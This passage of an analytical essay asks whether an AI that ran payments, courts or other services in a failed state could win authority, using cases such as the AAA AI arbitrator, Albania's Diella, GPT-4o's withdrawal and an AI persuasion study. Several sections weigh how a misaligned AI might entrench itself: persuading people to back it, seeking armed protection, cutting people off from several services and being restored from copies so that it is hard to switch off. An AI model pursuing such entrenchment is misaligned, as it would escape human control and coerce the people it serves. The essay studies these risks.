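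A marketplace can enforce a ruling that the seller doesn't accept. It can take $60 from someone who thinks its decision is absurd, so the number of disputes it closes is weak evidence of its authority.

Buyers bring their complaints voluntarily, but that may be because suing over a $60 phone would cost more than the phone. People in a failed state often have no good alternative either.

An AI that ran a city's payments would have the same tools as a marketplace. Like the managers of Zaad in Somaliland, it could freeze a trader's money, for instance until a delivery of flour arrived. It could also deduct unpaid rent from a tenant's wages.

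### Land, violence, custody and cash

Exclusion works badly when the losing party holds something that the provider cannot take back. Suppose a farmer has ploughed over his neighbour's boundary. The strip earns him $30 a month, and having an account instead of using only cash is worth $20 a month to him. If the AI fines him $10 a month, he pays and keeps the strip. If it fines him $40 a month, he stops using the account and keeps the strip anyway. No fine will make him give up the strip, because the most he can lose is the value of the account, which is less than the strip earns. The Taliban, by contrast, could threaten arson to enforce a settlement over a forest.

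Violence is harder still, because someone whose neighbour has beaten him needs protection that night. Freezing the neighbour's account might deter another beating or provoke one. The neighbour could also get around the freeze by forcing someone with a working account to buy things for him.

In a custody dispute, someone may have to fetch the child. If the AI instead cut off a father's wages to make him hand over his daughter, she might go hungry while he refused.

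Cash makes it harder for an AI to decide a case and to enforce its ruling. A loan in banknotes leaves no payment record, so the AI might have only the word of the two people involved. If the borrower also earns his living in cash and loses the case, the AI has nothing to seize.

An AI without intermediaries could therefore do well as a commercial judge but poorly as any other kind. A trader might follow its decisions about invoices but go to a militia when someone occupied his house. The AI would then have authority over some of his affairs, but the militia would still control the ones people fight over.

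### What courts have let machines do

For years, Estonia was the usual example of a country with a robot judge. Wired reported in March 2019 that the country was building one. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated that the justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a system for small claims, supposedly those up to €7,000.

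In February 2022, the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* called the Wired article misleading and said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition. Later that year, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) still described Estonia as piloting AI judgments. *Robot judge*, a summary by the law firm Ellex, says that Estonia uses no AI judges.

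The ministry did plan to automate one procedure, the order for payment, which creditors use to collect simple debts. One department of one courthouse handles these orders, which make up about half of Estonia's civil cases. Software already generates and sends the documents, while court officials run the process. In procedures of this kind, a debtor who objects can normally have an ordinary court decide the case. A machine could therefore handle many claims without having to choose between conflicting accounts of what happened.

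China has three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, where human judges hear cases online. This can be quick. Early on, a hearing in Hangzhou took 28 minutes on average and a whole case 41 days. Chen and colleagues write that China has made AI in the courts a national priority, but their example is software that helps human judges by recommending precedents and formulating judgments based on past decisions.

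In November 2025, China's internet courts gained disputes over personal data, virtual assets and unfair competition online, while more routine online cases went back to local courts, according to Marks & Clerk's *China adjusts internet court jurisdiction for digital disputes*. The Supreme People's Court removed five types of case from the internet courts, including some copyright disputes, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction*. The routine cases would have been the natural ones to keep if China had wanted these courts to lead in machine judging.

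### An AI arbitrator that needs a human signature

An arbitrator is a private judge whose decision, called an award, the two sides agree to accept. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator. It handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

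Both sides have to opt in to the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI-led process. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) describes the rules, which took effect in February 2026. The two sides exchange written arguments in rounds of ten business days, with no hearing. The AAA trained the AI on more than 1,500 of its construction awards. The AI summarises the claims and evidence, and both sides can correct the summary. It also selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the arbitrator tells the AI to write a legal analysis and a draft award, then revises the draft and takes responsibility for the result.

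By March 2026, the system had produced no awards. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) attributes this partly to the need for both sides' consent. A company that expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster procedure once a dispute has begun. A marketplace avoids this problem by getting users' consent when they sign up.

The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) figures for the savings are therefore best read as forecasts. Its *AI Arbitrator* claims that cases will cost 35 to 45 percent less and take 20 to 25 percent less time. But Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports an AAA estimate that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent.

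The AAA considers the system unsuitable for now in disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts, but expects to extend it eventually to consumer and employment cases. Companies often put arbitration clauses in their standard customer and employment contracts, so people could end up before an AI arbitrator without having thought about it. That would bring arbitration closer to the marketplace model.

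A related product could influence people without ruling on anything. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a "Resolution Simulator" that lets one side submit its case privately and see how the AI would decide it. The answer is not binding, but the association suggests using it to prepare for a settlement. In a collapsed city, two traders who each asked an AI how it would decide their dispute might settle on those terms, even if the AI had no power to enforce them.

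Courts still make the final decision on whether an arbitration was valid. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a litigant asked an American court to decide whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has handed his job to it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026) reports that the International Chamber of Commerce, an arbitration body, is preparing a framework that keeps the decision with the human arbitrator.

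The courts that can overturn an arbitrator's mistakes also make losers pay. An AI arbitrator in a failed state would have no court to do either.

### How fair people think a machine judge is

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether Americans think a machine judge is less fair than a human one. In September 2020, they gave each of 1,710 people one short story about a man called John Smith. In one version, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudge on the lens. In another, he asked for bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In a third, he asked for a lighter sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery.

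John lost in all 24 versions of the story. The versions varied in whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or hard to follow. When the algorithm held a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. When the reasoning was easy to follow, anyone could trace it through a flowchart and see how a different fact would have changed the result. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

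On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, and found a gap of 0.58 points. Their results imply averages of about 4.8 for the human judge and 4.2 for the algorithm. Both are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people did not, on average, rate the algorithm as unfair, even though John lost.

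In the second experiment, a hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and reasoning that people could follow raised them by 0.30. Both helped human and machine judges by similar amounts, so the gap remains when the two follow the same procedure. But an algorithm that offered both would gain about 0.58 points, enough to catch up with a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between those two.

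An AI could give everyone a hearing at little cost, which matters where human judges are overloaded. The American Arbitration Association's system provides only part of a hearing, because its users can check how the AI has understood their case but never get to speak.

The type of case affected ratings more than the type of judge. On average, people rated the bail and sentencing procedures at least a point higher than the refund procedure, where both the human (about 3.6) and the algorithm (about 3.2) scored below the midpoint. The seller's terms required John to use arbitration, which may have lowered the refund ratings, though the experiment did not test this. If the requirement did lower them, marketplaces may get many people to use a process that they think is unfair.

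Chen and colleagues thought the gap might be wider in the sentencing story, which called for moral judgement and had much more at stake, but they found no evidence that it was. Participants' beliefs about how often the judge was right accounted for about 29 percent of the gap, and beliefs about whether it considered all the facts accounted for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John accounted for 12 percent, and beliefs about whether he would feel he had been able to make his case accounted for only 2 percent. These percentages depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check, but they suggest that people might come to think a machine was as fair as a human if they believed it made fewer mistakes.

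Whether machines make fewer mistakes than people is still disputed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that in laboratory studies, people sometimes predict as well as algorithms and sometimes worse. It describes one study in which judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. In another, judges did better than the PSA, an American risk score whose recommendations were unnecessarily harsh.

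People may also have become more used to machines since 2021, when chatbots were not yet common. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. But people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, and the association has an AI product to promote.

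Having a human approve the machine's work might not reassure everyone. Chen and colleagues cite a study by the law professor Ric Simmons, who found that people were sceptical of human judges who relied on predictive algorithms.

### When the other judge takes bribes

The participants in these experiments lived in a country with working courts, and the stories described the human judge favourably. The bail judge, for example, was very experienced and highly accurate. In a failed state, the alternative to an AI may be a judge who sells verdicts or a commander who favours his relatives. Chen and colleagues did not test that comparison, and the AAA's survey of arbitration professionals provides no evidence on it.

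Corruption among human judges would probably make people more willing to accept an AI's rulings. Accuracy and thoroughness seemed to matter most to participants, and a judge who had taken a bribe would do badly on both. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato, whom Chen and colleagues quote, speculated in 1977 that computers might make law seem more impartial, because many people think judges cannot escape their biases and privileged position. He added that this would hold only if nobody programmed the computers to be biased.

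People who have lived under corrupt officials might suspect an AI judge of favouritism. A litigant in a collapsed city could not inspect the AI, and might assume, perhaps correctly, that it favoured the donor who paid for it or the militia that guarded its equipment.

Chen and colleagues have published their data, including how much each participant trusted legal authorities, so it should be possible to check whether the gap is smaller among people with little trust in them. This would be only weak evidence, because even a distrustful American can usually appeal against a decision and call the police.

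Researchers could test this better by putting the same stories to people whose local courts take bribes, with a corrupt judge, a militia commander and an AI as the possible decision-makers. They would also have to follow real disputes and see what the losers did. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments had nothing to lose, and someone who rates a procedure 5 out of 7 might still refuse to give up a field if the ruling went against them. People might rate the commander low for fairness and still choose him because he could make their neighbour leave.

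## Albania's AI minister and loyalty to a machine

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, which covers what the state buys from private firms. No other government had given an AI a cabinet seat. Albania is not a failed state, and nobody there relies on Diella for wages or food. But Albanians had to decide what they thought of a machine that was officially part of their government, while people who use an online marketplace seldom think of it as a government.

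### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. It told people which service they needed. A later version could speak, had an animated face, and wore the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in the north. AKSHI, the state's IT agency, built it with Microsoft, which supplied language models from OpenAI. By the middle of 2025, Diella had helped people obtain about 36,000 documents, though the website's existing software produced them.

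Tirana Times (2025) reports that Article 3 of the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for his new minister, Diella. The opposition Democratic Party still called the appointment "unconstitutional", according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* When the government played a video of Diella addressing parliament, opposition MPs shouted and banged their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Eighty-two MPs from the governing Socialist Party voted for the new cabinet, without the usual debate.

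Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, also brought a legal challenge. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha had agreed to appear as the e-Albania chatbot for one year, and learned that Diella had been made a minister when she watched the cabinet announcement at home. She asked a court to stop the government from using her likeness and sought €1 million in damages. The government says her claim has no basis.

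Diella's work changed much less than its title. In February 2026 it was still technically a chatbot, and an IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that it could make decisions by itself. In August, the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

On 17 November, Rama presented a new model in which a central body will buy on behalf of state institutions. Diella appeared in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Procurement will have its own administration, as Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Rama*. AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to collect papers for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second AI, Gjoni, for particular procurement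 processes. More than a year after Diella became minister for procurement, its planned duties were still mostly clerical.

### The inquiry into Diella's makers

In December 2025, a special court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director, her deputy and two technology company owners, but nobody had been indicted. Courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Later that month, the authorities arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). The suspect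 tenders did not include Diella's development.

Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. People could still threaten bidders this way even if the bids were scored by an AI that can't be frightened. The AI's records would show only that a firm had dropped its appeals.

People can also decide the result of a tender before any bids arrive. Suppose a ministry wants 500 laptops, and an official makes price worth 60 points and experience of supplying the state worth 40. A newcomer bids €400,000 and gets 60 points for price and 10 for experience, a total of 70. An established supplier bids €500,000, gets 48 points for price and 40 for experience, and wins with 88. If the official had made price worth 90 points and experience worth 10, the newcomer would have won by 92.5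 to 82.

An AI could apply either formula without favouring anyone, but the official who chose the formula would have decided who won. The ministry could truthfully announce that a machine had scored the bids, but calling the result the machine's decision would make it harder to see who was responsible.

Diella is almost the opposite of Hormuud, the Somali phone company, which had a lot of power and no official position. Diella's title probably gave power to Rama, if anyone, because he could present his government's choices as the work of something with no interests of its own. But the leader of the opposition Democratic Party's MPs called Diella a façade for government theft. Mark Marku, who teaches journalism at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that accusations against the agency inevitably affect how credible Diella seems.

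### Surveys about replacing politicians

The nearest evidence on performance legitimacy comes from surveys. Some suggest that many people would be willing to let an AI govern, though the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2019, IE University in Madrid asked people in eight European countries how they felt about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and a quarter were in favour. In 2021, it asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI with access to people's data, and 51 percent of Europeans were in favour.

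Opinion may have shifted in the two years between the surveys, which also covered different countries. But the second question also involved having fewer politicians, so someone who disliked parliament could say yes without having a high opinion of AI. In Spain, 66 percent supported the idea, while 69 percent of people in the UK opposed it. Support was highest in China, at 75 percent, but Chinese voters don't choose their national legislators in competitive elections, so the question meant something different there.

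In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by the two together. People rated the process and its results about equally well whether politicians decided alone or with an AI, but they tended to regard an AI that decided alone as illegitimate.

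These surveys and experiments are weak evidence of performance legitimacy because nobody in them had lived under an AI's rule. They measure what people expect, or how fed up they are with politicians. Diella cannot provide better evidence until it has a record in procurement. People in a failed state might accept an AI more readily because their alternatives are worse, but they might only be tolerating it until something better came along.

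### Fair procedure with nobody to blame

Rama's case for Diella is mostly about procedure. He said it never sleeps, doesn't need to be paid and has no personal interests. If software scored every bid by the same published rules, officials would have fewer chances to favour friends. The experiments in the last section also suggest that people would think better of a machine judge if it let them state their case and gave reasons they could follow.

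But people can value consistency only if they know which rules the machine is applying. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* notes that the government had not published details of how Diella's procurement software would work. AKSHI's own contracts had been confidential for years, according to ACQJ's *SPAK also at AKSHI*. If someone had secretly programmed the system to favour certain firms, it might do so consistently, without the evidence that a corrupt official leaves by treating similar bids differently.

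It is also unclear whom to punish when an AI makes a bad decision. Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors have arrested a former president and a deputy prime minister, Koha reports. Since they cannot arrest an AI, they would have to find out who built it, who set its rules and whether anyone had meant to cheat. The decree that makes Rama responsible for Diella gives voters and MPs someone to blame. In a city whose government had collapsed, residents might have nobody they could hold responsible.

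Rama seems to have accepted that businesses will not trust a machine's decisions unchecked. By August, the government had said Diella's decisions would be auditable, according to IntelliNews. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama says that, contrary to early statements about the idea, the process will not be closed off inside Diella, and anyone with concerns will be able to check it manually. He expects losers to want to look at every page at first, but hopes they will eventually believe that the winners deserved to win.

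The manual check may do more for procedural legitimacy than the AI does. It also requires what a failed state often lacks, such as complete records and someone with the power to cancel a contract. An AI provider there could publish its reasons, but a trader who found a mistake might have nobody to report it to except the AI.

### Affection for chatbots

Identity legitimacy looks like the hardest kind for an AI to win, yet some people become very attached to chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm and encouraging, with GPT-5. Users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite new protests, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

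The first protest shows that attachment can make an AI harder to switch off, even when nobody depends on it for food or money. But the protest delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by only about six months. GPT-4o was never entrenched by the definition in the first section, because it had no authority and the company in charge of it could remove it once few enough customers objected.

The protesters also risked little, since they could protest by writing to OpenAI or cancelling a subscription. The storekeepers who worked for the World Food Programme in Yemen faced prison if they displeased the Houthis, and the GPT-4o protests are no evidence that many users would take such a risk for a chatbot.

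Fondness for a chatbot also differs from identity legitimacy because it is mostly private. A million people may each feel that a chatbot understands them without feeling any closer to one another. A ruler with identity legitimacy benefits from people who think of themselves as a group and expect one another to be loyal. The campaign to save GPT-4o brought users together, but they had little in common beyond wanting to keep the model.

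### Persuading someone once

An AI might try to talk people into supporting it. The best evidence on how well this could work is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something non-political.

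Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, with weeks to prepare and cash bonuses of up to £1,000 on offer. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

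This advantage might disappear in a city where most people have basic phones. A text message holds 160 characters, so a reply of 294 words would take about 11 messages. An AI could call people instead, but these experiments tested only text.

The fourth experiment measured what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the non-political chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

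The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied about their political opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

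A misaligned AI could therefore be good at winning a single vote or getting someone to approve a transfer. Keeping people loyal is harder. The donors could lose at most £1, which the researchers had just given them. A trader who kept using an AI's payment system after a militia had banned it might lose his shop. He would also see the militia every day, whereas the participants had one conversation of about 14 minutes.

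An AI that ran payments could also talk to the trader every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow. They also note that participants and persuaders were strangers, so the AI's advantage may not hold against people an audience already knows and trusts. In a collapsed city, the AI would be competing with such people, including the trader's brother and his imam.

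### Whether a machine can be one of us

Something that isn't human can have identity legitimacy by standing for a cause, even if it can't be "one of us". Soldiers have died for flags, for example. But a flag can't give orders, so people obey whoever claims to speak for it. An AI would be unusual because it could both stand for a cause and tell its followers what to do.

The Albanian government gave Diella some signs of belonging. It speaks Albanian, wears national dress and has the face of an actor with a career of almost 40 years. These choices did not win over the opposition, and some Albanians objected that the costume represented only one region. The actor, Bisha, could also object to how the government used her face. She told Shehu that people had begun to call her "Minister Diella" in public, and that she sometimes worried about what the avatar would say.

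Belonging to a community usually involves sharing its risks as well as resembling its members. A village elder lives with the results of his rulings. If he makes an enemy of the next village, his own house may burn, and if he cheats his neighbours, they can shame his children. People can trust him partly because he has so much to lose. An AI could learn a clan's proverbs and genealogy, but it would have no house or children there. Its lack of a personal stake is a better reason to doubt that it could be one of us than the fact that it isn't human.

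In Rama's argument, this lack of ties is an advantage. Supporters of an AI judge in Somalia could argue that members of rival clans might trust it because it belongs to none. The economist Avner Greif has studied a human precedent in medieval Italy. From 1194, Genoa, where powerful clans had been fighting each other, hired an outsider called a podestà to govern for a year at a time. The city tried to stop him from forming local ties and audited his conduct before he left.

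The podestà's example supports relying on an outsider only under certain conditions. He brought soldiers, and the Genoese knew he would leave after a year. An AI provider would have no soldiers and might stay indefinitely. Residents would also need to believe that nobody local was secretly controlling it. Diella has no relatives, but Tirana Times notes that the agency running it is under the prime minister's authority, so Rama's opponents had an obvious reason to doubt its neutrality. Somalis might associate an AI with a particular clan, as they do Hormuud, if that clan's company sold the phones people used to reach it.

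Being neutral between clans is also a narrower advantage than belonging to one. Two families may let an outsider divide a field because neither trusts the other's elder. Neither has to feel loyal to the outsider, and either may stop cooperating once it thinks it can win by force. An AI in this role would have something closer to procedural legitimacy, and would keep it only as long as both families thought its decisions were fair.

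### Speaking through a person

An AI could avoid some of these problems by letting a respected local person announce its decisions. Suppose an elder hears a dispute over a well, sends the evidence to an AI by phone and reads out its ruling as his own. The residents already trust him, and he can shame anyone who refuses to comply. They may not know an AI is involved, just as participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not know what they were talking to.

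Diella is the reverse case, in which people run the government and a machine represents it. In both cases, the public may misunderstand who makes the decisions. The arrangement with the elder seems more likely to win loyalty, because he belongs to the community and people can hold him responsible.

But residents would be loyal to him. If the AI's rulings made him popular, residents would have no reason to defend the AI when somebody tried to switch it off, unless he told them how much he relied on it. He might defend it himself, especially if he could no longer handle so many cases alone. He could also start ignoring its advice or selling verdicts, and the AI might have no way of finding out. If residents discovered the arrangement, they might turn against him for deceiving them, or they might not mind as long as he kept giving the rulings.

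## What the cases share and where an AI would differ

Of the nine providers compared below, only the two with weapons became entrenched. The last column gives the furthest step each one reached from dependence to entrenchment. That column and the one on credit rest partly on judgement, because few surveys have asked users whom they thank or would obey.

| Provider | Service | Means of enforcement | People on site | Who can switch it off | Substitutes | Who gets the credit | Furthest step |
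|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban (before 2021) | Courts | Fighters | Judges, fighters, informants | Nobody succeeded | State courts, elders | The Taliban | Entrenchment |
| PCC, São Paulo | Order, trials, drug credit, protection in prison | Suspension and expulsion, with violence in reserve | Thousands of members | Nobody has succeeded | State police and courts | The PCC | Entrenchment |
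| Hormuud, Somalia | Phones, payments | Freezing accounts | Staff and agents with clan ties | Al-Shabaab in places; the central bank on paper | Cash, smaller rivals | Hormuud | Leverage, mainly over the government |
| Starlink, Ukraine and Sudan | Internet | Disconnection, speed limits | In Sudan, only resellers | SpaceX, perhaps Washington | Few and worse | SpaceX in Ukraine, resellers in Sudan | Leverage |
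| World Food Programme, northern Yemen | Food | Withholding food | Local staff and partners | The Houthis, donors | Few | Unclear | Dependence, with weak leverage |
| Novissi, Togo | Cash, partly targeted by algorithm | None beyond refusing payment | Mobile money agents | The government | Census data, village checks | Probably the government or the charity | Little dependence |
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Certificates | None | Officials | The ministry, Google | Menus and forms | The state | Little dependence |
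| Online marketplaces | Rulings on sales | Holding payments, closing accounts | None needed | The owner, courts | Other sites, courts | The marketplace | Leverage, perhaps authority over sales |
| Diella, Albania | Clerical work in procurement, mostly planned | None | Officials | The prime minister | Human officials | The prime minister, or nobody | None |

The table cannot show that weapons made the difference, because the Taliban and the PCC also judged disputes, had people on the spot and wanted to control how others behaved. None of the unarmed providers in war zones set out to govern, so their record is weak evidence of what would happen to one that tried. The World Food Programme came closest to trying when it insisted on choosing who got food, and the Houthis blocked it.

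### Whether anyone unarmed gained authority

No unarmed provider in the table clearly moved from leverage to authority. Marketplaces may have authority over sales on their own sites, but their users can usually turn to a court. Somali phone companies can reverse a mistaken payment and no one questions their right to do so, but people take their other disputes to elders or to al-Shabaab.

On a small scale, people can gain authority by providing a service without weapons. Mohammed Abdul Hassan has lived since 2006 in Doomey, a camp for displaced people in the Somali city of Beledweyne, where he founded a school and taught the children. Residents later elected him president of the camp, and aid organisations now coordinate with him, according to ABC Color's *Desplazados, extorsión y fatiga de donantes* (2026). Holding the post doesn't prove that residents follow his decisions, but he seems to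 have gained some authority through the school. The peasant judges of Zama, the Colombian village that kept its own courts under the FARC, also had authority without weapons. In both places, the people in charge lived in the community.

The unarmed providers in war zones all had to deal with someone who was armed. In November and December 2023, more than a dozen bombings in and around Mogadishu targeted Hormuud, killing at least three employees and destroying offices, towers and vehicles. ADF's *Dismantling al-Shabaab Finances a Tough Task for Somalia* (2024) reports that analysts blamed al-Shabaab and thought the company had refused to pay the group's taxes. Somali payment firms have also faced contradictory orders. When the government introduced a 5 percent sales tax, al-Shabaab threatened to punish any firm that implemented it, according to Garowe Online's *Al-Shabaab Threatens Financial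 Institutions Over Somalia's New 5% Sales Tax*.

Starlink is a partial exception. The RSF taxed people who resold the service in Sudan, but no armed group there or in Ukraine could force SpaceX itself to do anything. Only the American government could. In the peaceful cases, governments and courts made the final decisions.

Being needed gave these providers some protection. Al-Shabaab sometimes guards Hormuud's equipment because it considers the network essential to the population and to its own operations, according to African Security Network's *Zakat, prélèvement de taxe et extorsion* (2026). But it also charges the company for being there, so being indispensable can keep a provider in business without freeing it from the armed group's power.

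### Lack of force

Armed governors use force both to make people comply and to keep rivals away. An AI could get some compliance without weapons. Lessing and Denyer Willis compare the PCC's files with an economic model of the Law Merchant, the private commercial law of medieval Europe. In that model, traders ask a central judge about each other's records and refuse to deal with anyone who has ignored a ruling, so no state has to enforce their contracts. An AI's payment records could work the same way on anyone who wanted to keep trading.

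Keeping rivals away is much harder, because an armed group can survive being cut off. After President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud returned to office in 2022, Somalia's government tried to cut off al-Shabaab's funding by freezing bank accounts and closing mobile money channels, as part of a wider campaign. Global Initiative (2025), a research network on organised crime, reports early gains but says the military and financial offensives had both stalled by mid-2023.

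Al-Shabaab's extortion income in Mogadishu did fall later. In August 2026, UN monitors reported that it had dropped from $12–15 million a month to $5–9 million, which they attributed to security operations and drought. The level is uncertain, since Global Initiative's estimates imply less than $3 million a month from the city. But if the monitors are right about the cause, security operations and drought reduced the group's income more than freezing its accounts did.

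An AI could look for an armed protector, but even the Taliban's judges had trouble with theirs. They had no police and depended on fighters to enforce rulings. The most important commanders could resist, and the leadership had to negotiate with them, according to the Social Science Research Council essay *How the Taliban Justice System Contributed to their Victory in Afghanistan*. Those judges and commanders at least belonged to the same movement. A militia guarding an AI's equipment would have no such tie to the AI, and could demand money or favourable rulings in return.

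The other substitute is a population that will resist together, as Zama's villagers did. Residents would have to risk their lives for the AI, and nothing in the cases suggests that they would.

Lack of force is therefore the strongest of the three objections to the analogy. Force matters less for settling invoices than for surviving a challenge from an armed group, and an AI that couldn't survive one would not be entrenched.

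### Lack of local personnel

How much this matters depends on the service. Someone has to carry flour to a village, whereas a payment needs only a phone and a network. If a service is profitable, local people may also deliver it without being hired. SpaceX had no employees in the Darfur town of Tawila, but residents got online because Saleh Yaqoub could make money by selling them internet access by the hour. An AI that paid commission could probably find people like him. But like SpaceX, it would have trouble stopping an armed group from taxing them or telling them whom to serve.

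An AI would also lack people who could vouch for it. The example of Taliban judges suggests that this problem is manageable. Many of them were partly outsiders, because they had spent about ten years in religious schools far from their families and villages, and the Taliban moved them around. They also belonged to one side in a war, but the SSRC essay argues that people accepted their competence partly because the schools that certified their knowledge of Islamic law were formally independent of the Taliban.

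An AI could seek a similar endorsement. Respected clerics or merchants might give it old cases, compare its rulings with their own, and announce how often the rulings matched. This could persuade people that the AI knew the law, but it would not make the AI a fellow believer, as the Taliban's judges were to most people who came before them.

This objection is serious for food, healthcare and evictions, and weaker for payments and commercial disputes. Money and endorsements can partly make up for missing staff, but they leave the AI dependent on people it can't protect.

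### Lack of presence

Physical distance is the weakest objection, since the PCC's leaders govern from prison. Taliban judges did travel to villages, but they avoided courthouses and special dress because these would have helped Western troops find them.

Al-Shabaab can extort money in cities without entering them because of its informants, Corrado Čok of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the news agency EFE, whose report ABC Color carried. A source in the Doomey camp claimed that three in five people there might have some connection to the group. Bravin Onditi, a researcher at the Horn International Institute for Strategic Studies, thought this figure reflected fear more than fact, but added that people keep quiet when they believe the group can reach them at home.

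An absent ruler's hold therefore depends on whether people expect it to be able to reach them. Al-Shabaab can send a gunman, so distance does little to weaken its hold. An AI could reach people only through their accounts. But distance would also protect the AI, since nobody in the city could bomb its data centre.

In Darfur, SpaceX could disconnect any dish, yet it had no authority over the people who used them. It also never asked for any.

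### Advantages over a human governor

An AI could run several services at once, which would make exclusion a stronger threat. In the earlier example, a farmer kept a strip of his neighbour's land because it earned him $30 a month and his payment account was worth only $20. Suppose the same AI also ran his clinic and his irrigation pump, together worth another $15 a month to him. Losing all three would cost him $35 a month, so he would give up the strip. But cutting a family off from a clinic over a strip of land might turn the whole village against the AI.

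Running several services would not protect the AI from a militia either. As Hormuud expanded into other industries, a senior official told Sahgal that it "was just taking over the whole country", but bombers attacked the company two years later.

An AI would be harder to remove than a human governor, because nobody could assassinate it and its operator could restore it from a copy. Somalia's intelligence agency says it killed al-Shabaab's finance chief in January 2026 and his predecessor in October, though allAfrica's *Somalia* notes that nobody could independently verify its account of the October operation.

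Armed groups often cope with losing leaders. The PCC outlasted the coup against its founders, and the Taliban stayed united through two decades of American targeted killings. An AI would have its own succession problem whenever its developer replaced the model. A new version might decide the same land dispute differently, so people who had won under the old version would have reason to worry.

An AI would have a clearer advantage in limiting petty theft. Sahgal cites Somalia's auditor general, who found that only $13.3 million of the $17.0 million the European Union allocated to the country in 2018 and 2019 reached the federal government's account. The finance ministry disputed this. If an AI paid people directly, fewer officials could take a share, though people could still steal goods, as they did in Yemen.

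An AI that handled every payment would also know far more about people's money than a tax collector does. Somali phone companies already have some of this advantage over the state. They helped keep the 2017 communications law from including a clause that would have required them to give information to the regulator.

But armed groups may not tolerate a provider that knows so much. Hormuud's first mobile money service displayed users' full names. Al-Shabaab saw it as a surveillance tool and banned it, and the company then switched to anonymous payments capped at $300, according to Dawan Africa. Similar fears contributed to al-Shabaab's 2014 ban on mobile internet. An AI known to watch every account would probably face the same suspicion.

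### Power, networks and an owner abroad

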